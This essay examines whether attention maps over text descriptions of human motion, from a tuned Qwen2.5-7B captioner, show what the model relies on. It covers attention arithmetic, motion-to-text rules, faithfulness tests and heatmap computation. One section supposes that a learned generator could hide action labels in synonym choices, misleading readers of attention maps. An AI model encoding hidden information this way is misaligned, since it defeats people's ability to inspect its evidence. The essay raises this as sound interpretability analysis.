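# What attention maps over text descriptions of human motion can and cannot show

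## The map, the model and the claim

In motion understanding, a part of computer vision, a program receives a recording of a moving body and has to name the movement, describe it in a sentence or answer questions about it. The recording is usually a list of joint positions, not a video. One recent approach uses fixed rules to turn that list into text and gives the text to a language model. People can read the text too, so they can colour each word by how much attention the model gave it while producing an answer. The coloured text is called an attention map.

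Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) published two such maps in *Encoder-Free Human Motion Understanding via Structured Motion Descriptions*, with yellow for low attention and red for high. In both, the red falls where one would hope. For the caption "walking in place", it falls on trajectory segments, the lines that track where the whole body goes, and on joint angles that rise and fall in cycles. For "waving with right hand", it falls on the lines about the right shoulder and right elbow.

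Zhang and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model that they had trained further to write captions, and aggregated its attention weights over the input text across all layers to make a map for each of two captioning examples. They concluded that the model focuses on the parts of the text most relevant to the caption, "demonstrating interpretable reasoning traces". In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that attention "directly reveals which body parts and trajectory segments the model relies on". They report no test of either map, such as deleting the red lines to see whether the caption changed, and they show no map for an incorrect caption.

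Whether their conclusion follows depends on what an attention weight is, and that takes some knowledge of the system that produces it.

### From joints to tokens

The captioner was trained on HumanML3D, a dataset of 14,616 motion clips with 44,970 captions. *Event-T2M* (2026) reports that the clips run at 20 frames per second and average 7.1 seconds, and that the captions average 12 words. Each frame lists three coordinates for each of 22 joints. Zhang and colleagues print one waving clip in full. It lasts 4.1 seconds, so it has 82 frames and 5,412 numbers. Their rules turn these numbers into 87 lines of text, including "Right Elbow Flexion (bending arm): increases 20° → 117° [0.0s–1.1s]".

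In this report, "motion description" means the whole text. A segment is a line that covers one joint angle or trajectory axis over one time interval, and a block is all the segments under one header, such as [Right Elbow].

Most earlier systems passed the recording through a learned encoder, a network that compresses a motion into vectors with no human-readable meaning. An attention map over those vectors would not highlight anything a person could name. Readable input is therefore an advantage, whether or not the conclusions drawn from it are sound.

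A language model first splits text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a number or a symbol. A full motion description is about 4,000 tokens long. The model turns each token into a long vector (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B) and updates all the vectors in every layer. Each layer contains several heads, parallel operations that let one token's vector use information from the vectors of others. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers for this model, with 28 heads in each.

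The model then writes the caption one token at a time. At each step, it uses the description and the caption so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then adds one token. Each caption token therefore has its own set of attention weights, so the weights for "waves" are different from those for "right" in the same caption. The model has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 heads in total, and each head assigns a weight to each of the roughly 4,000 description tokens. That makes about 3.1 million weights for a single new token. A heatmap shows only one colour per description token, so someone has to choose how to reduce these millions of weights to a few thousand values, and different choices can produce different heatmaps.

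Qwen2.5-7B could not write usable HumanML3D captions as it came, so Zhang and colleagues adapted it with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. This matters for reading the model's maps. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing each large weight matrix W₀ and adding a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. A square matrix 3,584 wide has about 12.8 million entries. At the rank of 16 that Zhang and colleagues chose, A and B have 114,688 between them, less than one per cent. The whole model has about 40 million trainable numbers out of 7.6 billion.

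The correction is small, but it changes the model's behaviour a great deal. One test measures how often a caption can be matched to its own motion in a pool of 32. When the input was a shortened description covering only the three most active joints, the match was correct for 7.5% of the untuned model's captions and 54.7% of the tuned model's. The adapters also sit in all the linear layers, including those that determine where attention goes. An attention map from the tuned model therefore doesn't show how Qwen2.5-7B handles such text in general.

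### One head, worked by hand

The operation inside a head has not changed much since Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design on which Qwen2.5 and most other language models build. From each token's vector the head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Stacked in rows, these make the matrices Q, K and V, and the head computes

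Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large when the vectors are long. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Those shares are the attention weights. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors.

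Suppose the entire text is "elbow", "knee", "person", in that order, and the model is about to write the next token. The relevant update is the one for "person", the last token. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let d = 4, so √d = 2, and let the query for "person" be (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
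| elbow | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| knee | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| person | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

If the value vectors are (4, 0) for "elbow", (0, 4) for "knee" and (1, 1) for "person", the head's output is 0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 4) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (2.75, 1.07). An attention map shows only the three weights, not the value vectors.

Each weight is a share of a total of 1, so it depends on the scores of other tokens. If the score for "knee" rose from 1 to 2, the weight on "elbow" would fall from 0.67 to 0.47, even though the score for "elbow" had not changed. The order of the text also matters, because the model blocks every token from drawing on later ones. "Knee" could use only "elbow" and itself, and "elbow" would put its full weight of 1 on itself.

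### A map that looks right

Vaswani and colleagues hoped that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Researchers have argued ever since about whether it does, and much of the argument depends on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and it can be either one without the other.

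The waving clip shows how easily the two can differ. (The paper does not state whether this clip is the one behind its heatmap, but the caption is essentially the same.) Little moves in it except the right arm. The trajectory and legs are static, and the left arm either holds its position or stays static. Everything that rises, falls or repeats is described in the [Right Shoulder] and [Right Elbow] blocks. The elbow alone takes up six segments, and the shoulder's rotation "repeats 5 cycles".

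Anyone who knows the caption expects red in those two blocks, but a plain text search for "increases", "decreases" and "repeats" would colour the same blocks. A model that tends to attend to any text with many changing numbers, whether or not the caption depends on that text, might colour them too. Because such different processes can produce the same picture, a picture that looks right is weak evidence for any one of them.

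The model has to get the side from the description, not from a habit of writing "right hand" because most people are right-handed and most captions mention the right hand. *TM2T* (2022), which presents an earlier captioning system, says researchers normally add a mirror image of each motion in this dataset and swap "left" and "right" in its captions. Zhang and colleagues used 23,384 training clips, about twice 80% of the dataset's 14,616 motions, as expected if they mirrored an 80% training split. A model that always wrote "right" would be wrong on the mirror image of every right-handed clip.

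The model did not necessarily get the side of the wave from the red lines. Every description also includes the left arm, and "Left Elbow Flexion (bending arm): holds at 24°" is enough to rule out a left-handed wave. A model could infer the side from the still left arm even if most of its attention went to the busier text about the right arm. There is no evidence that the tuned model works this way, but the published map does not rule it out. The description also never mentions a hand, and its joint angles stop at the elbow. The model learned in training to connect a bending elbow with a waving hand, and no colouring of the input can show that connection.

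Jacovi and Goldberg insist that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more, and that claim needs checking. They hold methods advertised as inherently interpretable to the same standard, and there seems to be no reason to exempt the "interpretability by design" that Zhang and colleagues advertise. They do not require perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies and a counterexample will nearly always turn up. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. There is no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the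 available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

### Reading, influence and reasoning

Part of the trouble is that "relies on" can mean different things, which need different evidence. Someone who cites the waving map might mean that the model read the right-arm lines, that those lines influenced the caption, or that the map shows how the model reasoned from them to "waves".

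Attention weights are most directly evidence of what a model reads, because they record where each head drew from in each update. A map that combines them by a stated method supports a claim about where attention went. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues write, roughly, that the map displays which parts of the description the model "attends to when producing a caption", which is much safer wording than the paper's.

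Attention weights can correlate with a model's errors. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) gave ten language models prompts that assert a false claim X in the form "I [verb] that X" and then ask "Do I [verb] that X?". For each question, it measured the share of attention that the last token of the prompt placed on X. This share was higher on wrongly answered questions in all ten models, and significantly so in nine, even after adjusting for the length of the claim. But the weights don't show what the models did with the claim, and the correlation alone does not establish that attending to it caused the errors.

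If the right-arm lines influenced the caption, then some change to them should change the caption. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds a general test on this idea. If an explanation is faithful, people who have seen it should be better at guessing the model's answers to slightly altered versions of the same question. That work studied explanations that models write about themselves, but the principle also applies to attention maps. Someone who trusts the waving map should predict that replacing "repeats 5 cycles" with a static shoulder will affect the caption more than a comparable edit to the left knee. If the map does not improve such predictions, it does not support the claim that the model "relies" on the right-arm lines.

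In the paper by Zhang and colleagues, the closest evidence on influence comes from comparing whole versions of the system. Leaving the trajectory out of every description barely affected caption quality. CIDEr, a score for overlap with human captions, went from 53.16 to 53.34, and the share of captions that picked out their own motion fell from 58.4% to 57.4%. The authors suggest that a model can infer some global movement from the joint angles alone, since cyclic bending of hips and knees implies walking, which seems reasonable. Red on the trajectory lines of the walking map therefore does not show that the caption needed them. But these scores are averages over a test set, so the trajectory may still have influenced the caption for the one clip on the map.

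Claims about reasoning need the most evidence, and research on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, illustrates how far an attention map can fall short of providing it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) used images in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for the answer. The models' deeper layers attended more to that region than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found the same pattern in the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When shown an animal with three legs, the model attended to the right details but gave the wrong count, which the paper attributes to memorised knowledge overriding what was in the picture. These results come from images rather than motion descriptions, and neither implies that the attended region had no effect on the answer. But a reader who saw only the heatmaps would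 have credited the models with sound reasoning in cases where they went wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating a heatmap as an explanation assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Waving fits that assumption poorly. A shoulder that rotates back and forth suggests a wave if the arm is raised and the elbow bent, but something else, perhaps a walker's swinging arm, if the arm hangs at the side. The meaning depends on the combination of these details, which a map that gives each line its own colour cannot record.

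## Writing the motion as text

An attention map can colour only the text the model is given, so what it can show depends partly on the rules that convert the motion to text. These rules determine which joint's name a movement is listed under, how many lines it takes up and whether it appears at all. The rules are not learned, and the same recording always gives the same text.

### From positions to angles

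Zhang and colleagues first replace joint positions with joint angles. At each frame, the pelvis and the two hip joints fix which way the body faces and which way is up. The rules then work outward along the skeleton and measure each joint relative to the part it hangs from: the hip relative to the pelvis, the knee relative to the hip, the elbow relative to the shoulder. Hip flexion, which grows as a person raises the thigh, has the formula

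θ = arccos(v̂ · ê)

where v̂ is the direction from hip to knee and ê is the vertical axis of the pelvis. Both have length 1 and lie in the sagittal plane, the plane in which a leg swings forward and back. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and arccos turns the cosine back into an angle.

The formula needs two additions to give the numbers in the descriptions. The axis has to point down so that a leg hanging straight measures roughly zero instead of 180°. An arccosine is never negative, so by convention flexion is counted as positive and extension, with the thigh behind the body, as negative. For a thigh 40 cm long, an angle of 81° puts the knee about 40 cm in front of the hip and 6 cm below it.

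The result is 26 angles per frame: three each for the pelvis, the lower back, each hip and each shoulder, two for the neck, and one for each knee, ankle and elbow. Since every angle is relative to the body part before it, "elbow at 117°" reads the same whether the upper arm is raised or hanging. A reader or a model has to work out the position of the hand from several lines.

Measuring rotation takes an extra step because the direction of a bone does not show how far the bone has rolled around its own length. The rules use the next bone along, which for shoulder rotation is the forearm. When someone waves with a bent right elbow, the upper arm rolls and the forearm swings from side to side, so the wave appears under "Right Shoulder Rotation", where few people would think to look for it. Most angle names include a plain explanation, such as "(bending arm)" for elbow flexion, but this one does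 not.

The rules also track the pelvis through the room along four axes: forward, sideways, height and the direction the body faces. The last axis duplicates one of the 26 angles, so a full description reports turning twice, as "Body Rotation" in the trajectory block and as "Pelvis Rotation" in the [Pelvis] block. In the waving clip, both lines give 6°. A model could learn about a turn from either line, so red on one line is poor evidence that the model needed that line.

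### From curves to lines

There are now 30 curves, 26 for the angles and four for the trajectory. The rules smooth each one with a moving average over 7 frames, or 0.35 seconds, and then cut it at its peaks and valleys. A rise or fall counts only if it is at least 5° for a joint angle, 0.03 m for pelvis position or 15° for body direction. Each joint-angle piece becomes a segment with one of four labels. "Increases" and "decreases" mark large changes, "holds" marks small ones, and "repeats N cycles" replaces a run of rises and falls of similar size, such as those of the hip during walking.

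Zhang and colleagues give the example of a left hip in a 5.8-second clip. At 20 frames per second, its curve has 116 values, which the rules reduce to three segments.

| Part of the curve | Change | Segment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to frame 18 | rises by 78° | increases 3° → 81° [0.0s–0.9s] |
| Frames 18 to 40 | falls by 74° | decreases 81° → 7° [0.9s–2.0s] |
| The rest | less than 5° | holds at 3° [2.0s–5.8s] |

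The second segment ends at 7° and the third holds at 3°, so the segments do not quite join. The text also omits the shape of the curve within each segment. Segments begin and end only at turning points, so a thigh that pauses halfway up produces the same line of text as one that rises evenly.

The last step puts all the segments into one text, with a line on the length of the clip at the top, then the trajectory, then a block for each of 13 body parts. Here are some lines for motion 014160, "a person waves with his right hand":

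```
Motion: 4.1s (82 frames at 20 FPS)
...
[Right Shoulder]
Right Shoulder Flexion (raising arm forward):
  increases: -8° → 30° [0.0s–1.4s]
  ...
Right Shoulder Rotation:
  repeats 5 cycles (-25° to 17°) [0.0s–4.0s]
[Right Elbow]
Right Elbow Flexion (bending arm):
  increases: 20° → 117° [0.0s–1.1s]
  decreases: 117° → 112° [1.1s–1.2s]
  ...
  decreases: 121° → 23° [2.6s–4.0s]
...
```

The first and last elbow segments describe the arm going up and coming down. The four between them describe wobbles of less than 10°. With a threshold of 10° instead of 5°, those four would be replaced, probably by a single "holds", and the block would have about half as much text to colour. Yet the five swings of the wave itself fit on one line. The amount of text about a movement is thus a poor guide to how much the movement matters, and a map that adds up colour over a block will partly reflect the choice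 of thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 3° to 15° and smoothing windows from 3 to 11 frames, as well as several thresholds for the trajectory. Accuracy on one of their question sets stayed between 66.7% and 71.0%, and they conclude that the format is not "a brittle, carefully tuned prompt generator". That seems right for accuracy, since chance alone could account for a spread of four points on a set of only 393 test questions. But the stability does not extend to the attention maps, because each setting produces a different set of lines.

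### Twenty-six angles or three

Most of the roughly 4,000 tokens in a full description describe joints that hardly move. Zhang and colleagues also use a short version of about 1,000 tokens, which keeps the trajectory but only the three angles with the largest range (highest minus lowest value in the clip). The short version led to better answers to questions, while the full version led to better captions.

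Selecting which joints to include adds information. In the waving clip, only the right arm's angles change noticeably, so the only joint lines in the short version would be for the right arm. The header [Right Elbow] would then be enough to answer "Which body part does the person use?", regardless of the numbers below it. Red on that header would look like attention to the elbow's movement, but the clue might be that the elbow was included at all.

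In the full version, the left elbow's "holds at 24°" is a line that a model can attend to and a map can colour. The short version shows that the left arm stayed still only by leaving that line out, so there are no tokens to attend to or colour. Someone comparing maps of the two versions could easily conclude that the model ignored the left arm in the short one, although the omission may have given the model just as much information.

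### Other ways to make motion readable

The usual alternative is a learned encoder. One common design matches each stretch of motion to the nearest entry in a learned codebook and passes on that entry's number. Another passes on a continuous vector. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built a system of the second kind, in which an encoder turns the whole motion into 256 numbers and a small network turns those into four token-sized vectors for Qwen2.5-7B. An attention map over this input would have only four cells.

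Rules can also produce ordinary sentences. *MotionScript* (2023) describes a system that turns 3D motion into structured natural language without training data, mainly to supply captions for models that generate motion from text. It sorts movements into coarse categories instead of giving angles, and it adds noise and merges statements at random so that the captions vary. This variation is useful in training data but would make an attention map harder to interpret, because two runs on the same clip could produce different words to colour, and a merged phrase may cover several joints.

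*LingoMotion* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026), by three of the four researchers who wrote the motion descriptions, makes a different compromise. It cuts joint-angle curves at their turning points, as the rules above do, and then groups the pieces by shape. Each group is a "motion letter", and each of 28 angles has its own alphabet, with 12 letters for right hip rotation, for example, and 20 for right elbow flexion. Each letter comes with its size, lowest value and duration, so one can redraw the curve from it. A person can read this code, but only with a chart of the shapes.

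*LingoMotion* also gives a rough idea of where such formats lose detail. Converting positions to angles and back was nearly exact, with an R² of 0.978, where 1 would be perfect. Converting angles to letters and back gave an R² of 0.716, so more than a quarter of the variation in the curves was lost. The motion descriptions use a slightly different set of angles, and nobody seems to have run the same test on them. But they cut curves in a similar way and do not record the shape of each piece, so cutting the curves probably loses more detail than measuring the angles does.

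In all these formats except the encoder's, a rule or a chart ties each symbol to something measured. Words can also be attached to features that a network has learned, and the result can look deceptively similar. *LLaTSA* (Shen, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) does this for power grids, to predict how generators will behave after a fault. The system cuts each measured curve into short patches and turns each patch into a learned vector. That vector then attends to the vectors of words from a list that the team compiled from terms in the field. The words that receive the most attention describe rising, falling, oscillating, damped and recovering behaviour.

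A highly weighted word in *LLaTSA* is tied to the measurements much more loosely than a word in a motion description. A motion description contains "increases: 20° → 117°" only after a rule has checked that the angle went up, but a patch in *LLaTSA* can put a high weight on a word for oscillation without any rule checking that something oscillated. The weight means that the word's vector was useful in a mixture, and the highest-weighted words were bound to sound relevant because the list came from the field's own vocabulary. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their analysis "does not assign a unique physical label to any token". The mixing does help, since their average normalised error on familiar kinds of faults rose from 0.31 to 0.43 without it, but a word can improve a prediction without describing the data.

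### What the accuracy figures establish

Zhang and colleagues tested their descriptions on two sets of multiple-choice questions about movements, BABEL-QA and HuMMan-QA, with at most ten options per question. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly with different inputs.

| Input and training | BABEL-QA | HuMMan-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Full description, tuned | 66.7 | 90.1 |
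| Learned motion tokens, tuned | 50.1 | 22.0 |
| Three-angle description, tuned | 73.3 | 91.0 |
| Three-angle description, no tuning | 35.6 | 31.7 |
| Random guessing | about 11.6 | about 10.0 |

The best earlier specialised system, IMoRe, scored 60.1% and 75.2%. So the descriptions work, and they beat learned tokens on the same language model by a wide margin. The margin on HuMMan-QA should be read with care, because the encoder behind the learned tokens had trained on recordings from the same source as BABEL-QA, while the HuMMan-QA motions came from depth cameras. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between the two kinds of input, found it small, and blamed the encoder for handling it badly. The 22.0% therefore reflects how one encoder performed on unfamiliar recordings and should not count against unreadable tokens in general. In captioning, where the encoder worked with familiar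 recordings, the gap was much smaller. There, 58.4% of captions were matched to the correct motion with descriptions and 55.5% with learned tokens.

The scores without tuning are well above chance, which suggests that the model can interpret some of the text using what it had already learned about bodies. It identifies the movements of body parts better than the overall action. Given a description of a waltz, the untuned model mentioned arm and leg movements but called the whole "a complex dance or exercise routine". In *How Much Do Large Language Models Know about Human Motion?*, Li, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) tested roughly the reverse task by asking several language models from 2024 or earlier to plan 20 movements for an animated figure. The best plans scored 4.68 out of 5 with human judges, but when the models had to choose a position for each body part, most models chose correctly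 between half and three quarters of the time. Knowing what a wave involves appears to be a separate skill from knowing what an elbow at 117° looks like, and tuning on motion descriptions has to connect the two.

The 90.1% score depends only on the model's answers, so it does not support the attention maps. Shuffling the colours on every map would leave the score unchanged. A high score also does not show that the model is reading the right lines, because several routes can lead to a correct answer, as the still left arm illustrated, and some questions hardly need the motion. One sample question asks which body part a person uses between a lunge and a reverse lunge. Most people could guess the answer, "Legs", without reading the motion description.

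The scores support a more modest claim, that the descriptions must contain much of what the tuned model needs and that the model must use it. The same language model, tuned on the same questions with learned tokens in place of text, reached only 22.0% on HuMMan-QA. It should have done better if the questions and options alone gave most answers away. The scores don't show which of the 87 or so lines the model uses.

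### What the text leaves out

The text loses detail at several stages. The 22-joint skeleton has no fingers or objects, so these are missing before the conversion starts. For example, one HumanML3D test motion has the human caption "the person is throwing a ball with his right hand", but the recording contains only the person. The conversion then discards small movements, so a 2 cm sideways shift or a 4° nod produces no segment. Smoothing also removes fast movements. If an arm trembles once every 0.35 seconds, each 7-frame window covers exactly one cycle, so the tremble averages out whatever its size.

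Zhang and colleagues saw these effects when they applied a model trained on BABEL-QA and HuMMan-QA to NTU RGB+D 60, a dataset of 60 everyday actions recorded with a Kinect depth camera. The dataset's skeleton has 25 joints, but the conversion drops the four for fingers and thumbs. With no training on the new actions, the model chose the correct action from ten options 20.5% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. It identified every throw and every hop correctly but scored 0% on a number of other actions, which Zhang and colleagues sort into two groups by cause.

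One group consists of activities missing from the model's training data, such as eating a meal, brushing teeth, putting on a jacket or glasses, checking a watch, typing and reading. They attribute this group to that gap in the data. The other group contains tearing up paper, wiping the face, touching the head, neck or back, and patting someone else on the back. These actions depend on objects or fine finger movements, so they are hard to distinguish using only a skeleton. More training can fix the first problem, but it can fix the second only to the extent that the skeleton's remaining joints reveal the action.

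The distinction is sound, but some actions do not fit neatly into one group. Typing depends on fingers as much as tearing paper does, and a book matters to reading. After one pass through the NTU training clips, accuracy rose to 83.8%, so missing training explains most of the initial failure. But that figure is an average over 60 actions, so it does not show how far the second group recovered. Some of the zeros may also be due to chance. Several single actions scored exactly 80%, which suggests that each had few test clips. With five clips, someone guessing among ten options would get all of them wrong 59% of the time.

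Attention weights always add up to 1, even when the text lacks the detail a caption needs. A captioner that writes "throws a ball" therefore has to attend to something, and some lines about the arm or shoulder may well turn red. The map cannot point to the ball, because no rule produced text about it, and it cannot show that the evidence is missing. The red lines might be a reasonable basis for a guess, since people who move like that are often throwing balls, or they might have nothing to do with it.

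Readable text can also contain errors that are hard to notice. The rules find the body's upward direction from the line between the midpoint of the hips and the pelvis joint, which are about 9 cm apart in the usual skeleton. In the NTU skeleton, the nearest equivalent to the pelvis joint is only about 1 mm from the midpoint, so camera noise would have mostly determined the direction and corrupted every angle that depends on it. Zhang and colleagues noticed this and used a joint higher up the spine. If they had missed it, the rules would still have produced readable lines about hips and elbows, and an attention map over those lines would have looked just as clear.

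### If a network wrote the text

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a learned generator could one day replace their hand-written rules. It might capture detail that the rules miss, but it would also introduce its own biases and errors, a problem they see in earlier systems that use a second model to turn video or images into text. The generator could also pass on information through its choice of words, which is a further concern for anyone reading attention maps.

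*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines a concept bottleneck model as one that first predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. For a wave, the concepts might be "right arm raised" and "forearm swinging". This is meant to let people read the concepts and see what the answer is based on. Leakage occurs when the predictions carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. For example, the network may have learned to output 0.83 for "right arm raised" when the person holds a cup and 0.87 when the hand is empty. The score would then look like a degree of confidence but also encode whether the person is holding a cup.

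*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses one form of leakage as the inequality I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's prediction of it, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the prediction contains more information about the answer than the true value does, the extra information must have come from something other than the concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated this excess for several designs, with one training run each. It was 0.0523 for the standard concept bottleneck model and 0.1084 for the worst design. One design scored near zero only because it bypasses its concepts and computes its answer from the image, so a low score does not prove that the concepts explain the answer.

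Plain words are to some extent safer than decimals, but they can still leak information about the action. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to "soft" labels, meaning probabilities, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* reports that it still occurs, more weakly, when concepts can only be 0 or 1. A text offers many more choices than a handful of yes-or-no labels. Suppose a generator can write either "bends" or "flexes" for the same elbow movement. That choice can encode a yes or a no, and six such choices can distinguish 64 cases, enough to identify any of the 60 NTU actions. The caption could then come from a code in the synonyms, even if every sentence were true. If a map showed red on "flexes", it would correctly mark a word the caption depended on, but a person would wrongly conclude that the elbow movement mattered.

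Nobody has shown that a motion-to-text generator does this, and the leakage results come from models with numerical concepts. The risk would depend a lot on training. If the generator and the captioner train together, with better captions as the only goal, training favors any code that improves the captions. The risk is lower if the generator learns only to imitate the existing rules and the captioner learns only from text that the rules produced. Separate training doesn't rule leakage out, because it has also turned up in concept models whose second part trained on the finished outputs of the first. Fixed rules remove this particular risk because the same curve always gives the same line, whether or not the hand is holding a cup.

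## Computing the map

Turning attention weights into colours takes seven steps: choosing the output token to explain, extracting its weights, combining heads and layers, combining tokens into segments, dealing with attention sinks, normalising the numbers and assigning colours. Most steps allow several reasonable choices, which can change which lines turn red. Zhang and colleagues give one sentence on how they combined the weights, and it doesn't specify most of these choices.

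| Step | What has to be decided | What Zhang and colleagues state |
|---|---|---|
| Output token | One word of the caption, or all of them | Nothing |
| Extraction | Which model, which part of the prompt | Tuned Qwen2.5-7B, motion description only |
| Heads and layers | Which to include; mean, sum or product | All layers; nothing on heads or formula |
| Segments | Colour tokens or whole lines; sum or mean | Nothing |
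| Attention sinks | Keep or remove | Nothing |
| Normalisation | What counts as high | Nothing |
| Colours | Colour scale | Yellow for low, red for high |

Their released code may answer some of these questions, but nobody could redraw either heatmap from the paper alone.

### Choosing a word and extracting its weights

In each head, the attention weights form a grid. Each row belongs to a token that draws information, and each column to a token it can draw from. A language model predicts each token from the vector of the token before it. In the caption "a person waves with his right hand", the weights that helped to produce "right" are therefore in the row for "his", while the row for "right" helped to produce "hand". Using the wrong row gives a map for the wrong word, and the mistake may be hard to notice because the map can look just as convincing.

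Researchers choose rows in different ways. *MVI-Bench* (2025), which tests models on misleading images, uses the first token of the answer. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) averages over all the generated tokens. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim use the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer. The start of the answer is a sensible choice if the answer is one word, such as "Legs", but a poor one if the answer is a caption that opens with "a". An average over the whole caption gives "a" and "with" as much weight as "waves". For a claim about waving, the natural choice is the row that produced "waves".

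Fast implementations of attention compute the grid of weights in pieces and never store all of it, so Nguyen and Salim had to run their models in a slower mode that keeps the weights. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the full grids of Qwen2.5-7B hold about 12.5 billion weights, or 25 gigabytes at two bytes each. A single row across all heads needs only about 6 megabytes.

That row also covers the instruction at the start of the prompt and the caption so far. Anyone who crops the map to the motion description should report the description's total share of attention, because after rescaling, a description that received 2% of the attention can look the same as one that received 60%.

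### Combining heads and layers

Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads, so it produces 784 separate maps for every output token. According to Qwen's model card, the heads in a layer share four sets of keys and values, but each head has its own queries and therefore its own attention weights.

Averaging is the simplest way to combine the heads, but it hides how many of them agree. Suppose 20 heads each put half of their attention on the [Right Elbow] block and the other 764 put 1% on it. The average is 2.25%, the same as if every head had put 2.25% there. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) gives examples from vision-language models that resemble the uneven case. It shows average maps over all heads, over the 20 heads identified as locating objects in an image, and over the remaining heads. The first two maps centre on the right object, but the third loses most of that focus. A clear average can therefore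 come from a small minority of heads. Some methods learn a separate weight for each head instead of averaging.

Summing the layers gives the same map as averaging them, because the sum is 28 times the mean and rescaling removes the factor. Attention rollout gives a different map because it multiplies the layers' grids together, which also credits a token for information that reached the output through other tokens. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), which studies how models read charts, tried multiplication but preferred summing because it "captured more interesting artifacts". *ChartGaze* (2025) averages only the early layers, based on a visual inspection of maps and earlier findings about where text and image interact. Researchers who choose a method because its maps look interesting will tend to get plausible maps whether or not the maps are faithful.

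Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Lapras* how much the choice of layer can matter. They trained several versions of ChatTS-7B, a language model that also accepts time series such as temperature readings. One version answers directly, another writes out its reasoning first, and a third, called Lapras, reasons through six internal vectors and writes only the answer. For one example question, they measured the percentage of attention that fell on the time series, averaged over heads.

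| Layer | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Lapras |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.95 | 3.39 | 17.35 |
| Middle | 11.18 | 4.65 | 6.54 |
| Last | 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.21 |

Of the three versions, Lapras leads at the first and last layers, and the version that answers directly leads at the middle layer. The version with written reasoning comes second at the first layer and last at the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that Lapras draws more directly on the time series, while written reasoning may lead the model to neglect parts of it. The numbers fit that reading, since Lapras is ahead of written reasoning at all three layers.

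However, all nine numbers come from a single question. Written reasoning also adds tokens that take up part of the attention total, which is fixed at 1, so the share for the time series would probably fall somewhat even if the model read the series in the same way. If Chen and colleagues had reported only an average over layers, readers could not have seen that the ranking changes with depth.

### Long segments collect more attention

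A description has thousands of tokens, so a readable map usually needs one number per segment or block. The obvious options are the sum and the average of its token weights, which can give opposite rankings. For example, in a description of 4,000 tokens whose weights sum to 1, suppose an elbow block has 120 tokens with a weight of 0.001 each, and a line about the hip has 15 tokens with a weight of 0.003 each. The elbow block ranks higher by sum (0.12 against 0.045), but the hip line ranks higher by average.

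| | Elbow block | Hip line |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 120 | 15 |
| Weight per token (mean) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Sum | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| Share of all tokens | 3% | 0.375% |
| Sum divided by share of tokens | 4 | 12 |

The elbow block has the higher sum, and the hip line has the higher mean. Both results are correct, but it is a mistake to report one as the other. The sum measures how much of the attention went to the block as a whole, and the mean measures how strongly the model attended to a typical token in it.

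The last row of the table shows what *Look Where You Say You're Looking* calls enrichment, the fraction of attention that a region receives divided by the fraction of tokens it contains. Evenly spread attention gives 1. Both parts of this description are above 1, so they received more attention than their size would predict. *Encoded but Unused* (2026), which studies errors in vision-language models, also corrects for region size. It divides the attention inside and outside an object by the number of tokens in each region, then compares the two results on a scale where evenly spread attention gives 1/2.

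This correction matters more for motion descriptions than for most texts, because the conversion rules produce more lines for joints that move. In the waving clip, the right arm accounts for about 20 of the 87 lines (23%): two headers, four angle names and 14 segments. Yet it has only four of the 26 angles (15%). The left arm has the same four angles but takes up only ten lines, because it hardly moves. Lines about movement are also longer ("Increases: 112° → 120° [1.2s–1.6s]" takes more tokens than "static at 8° throughout"), so the right arm has an even larger share of the characters, roughly 28%.

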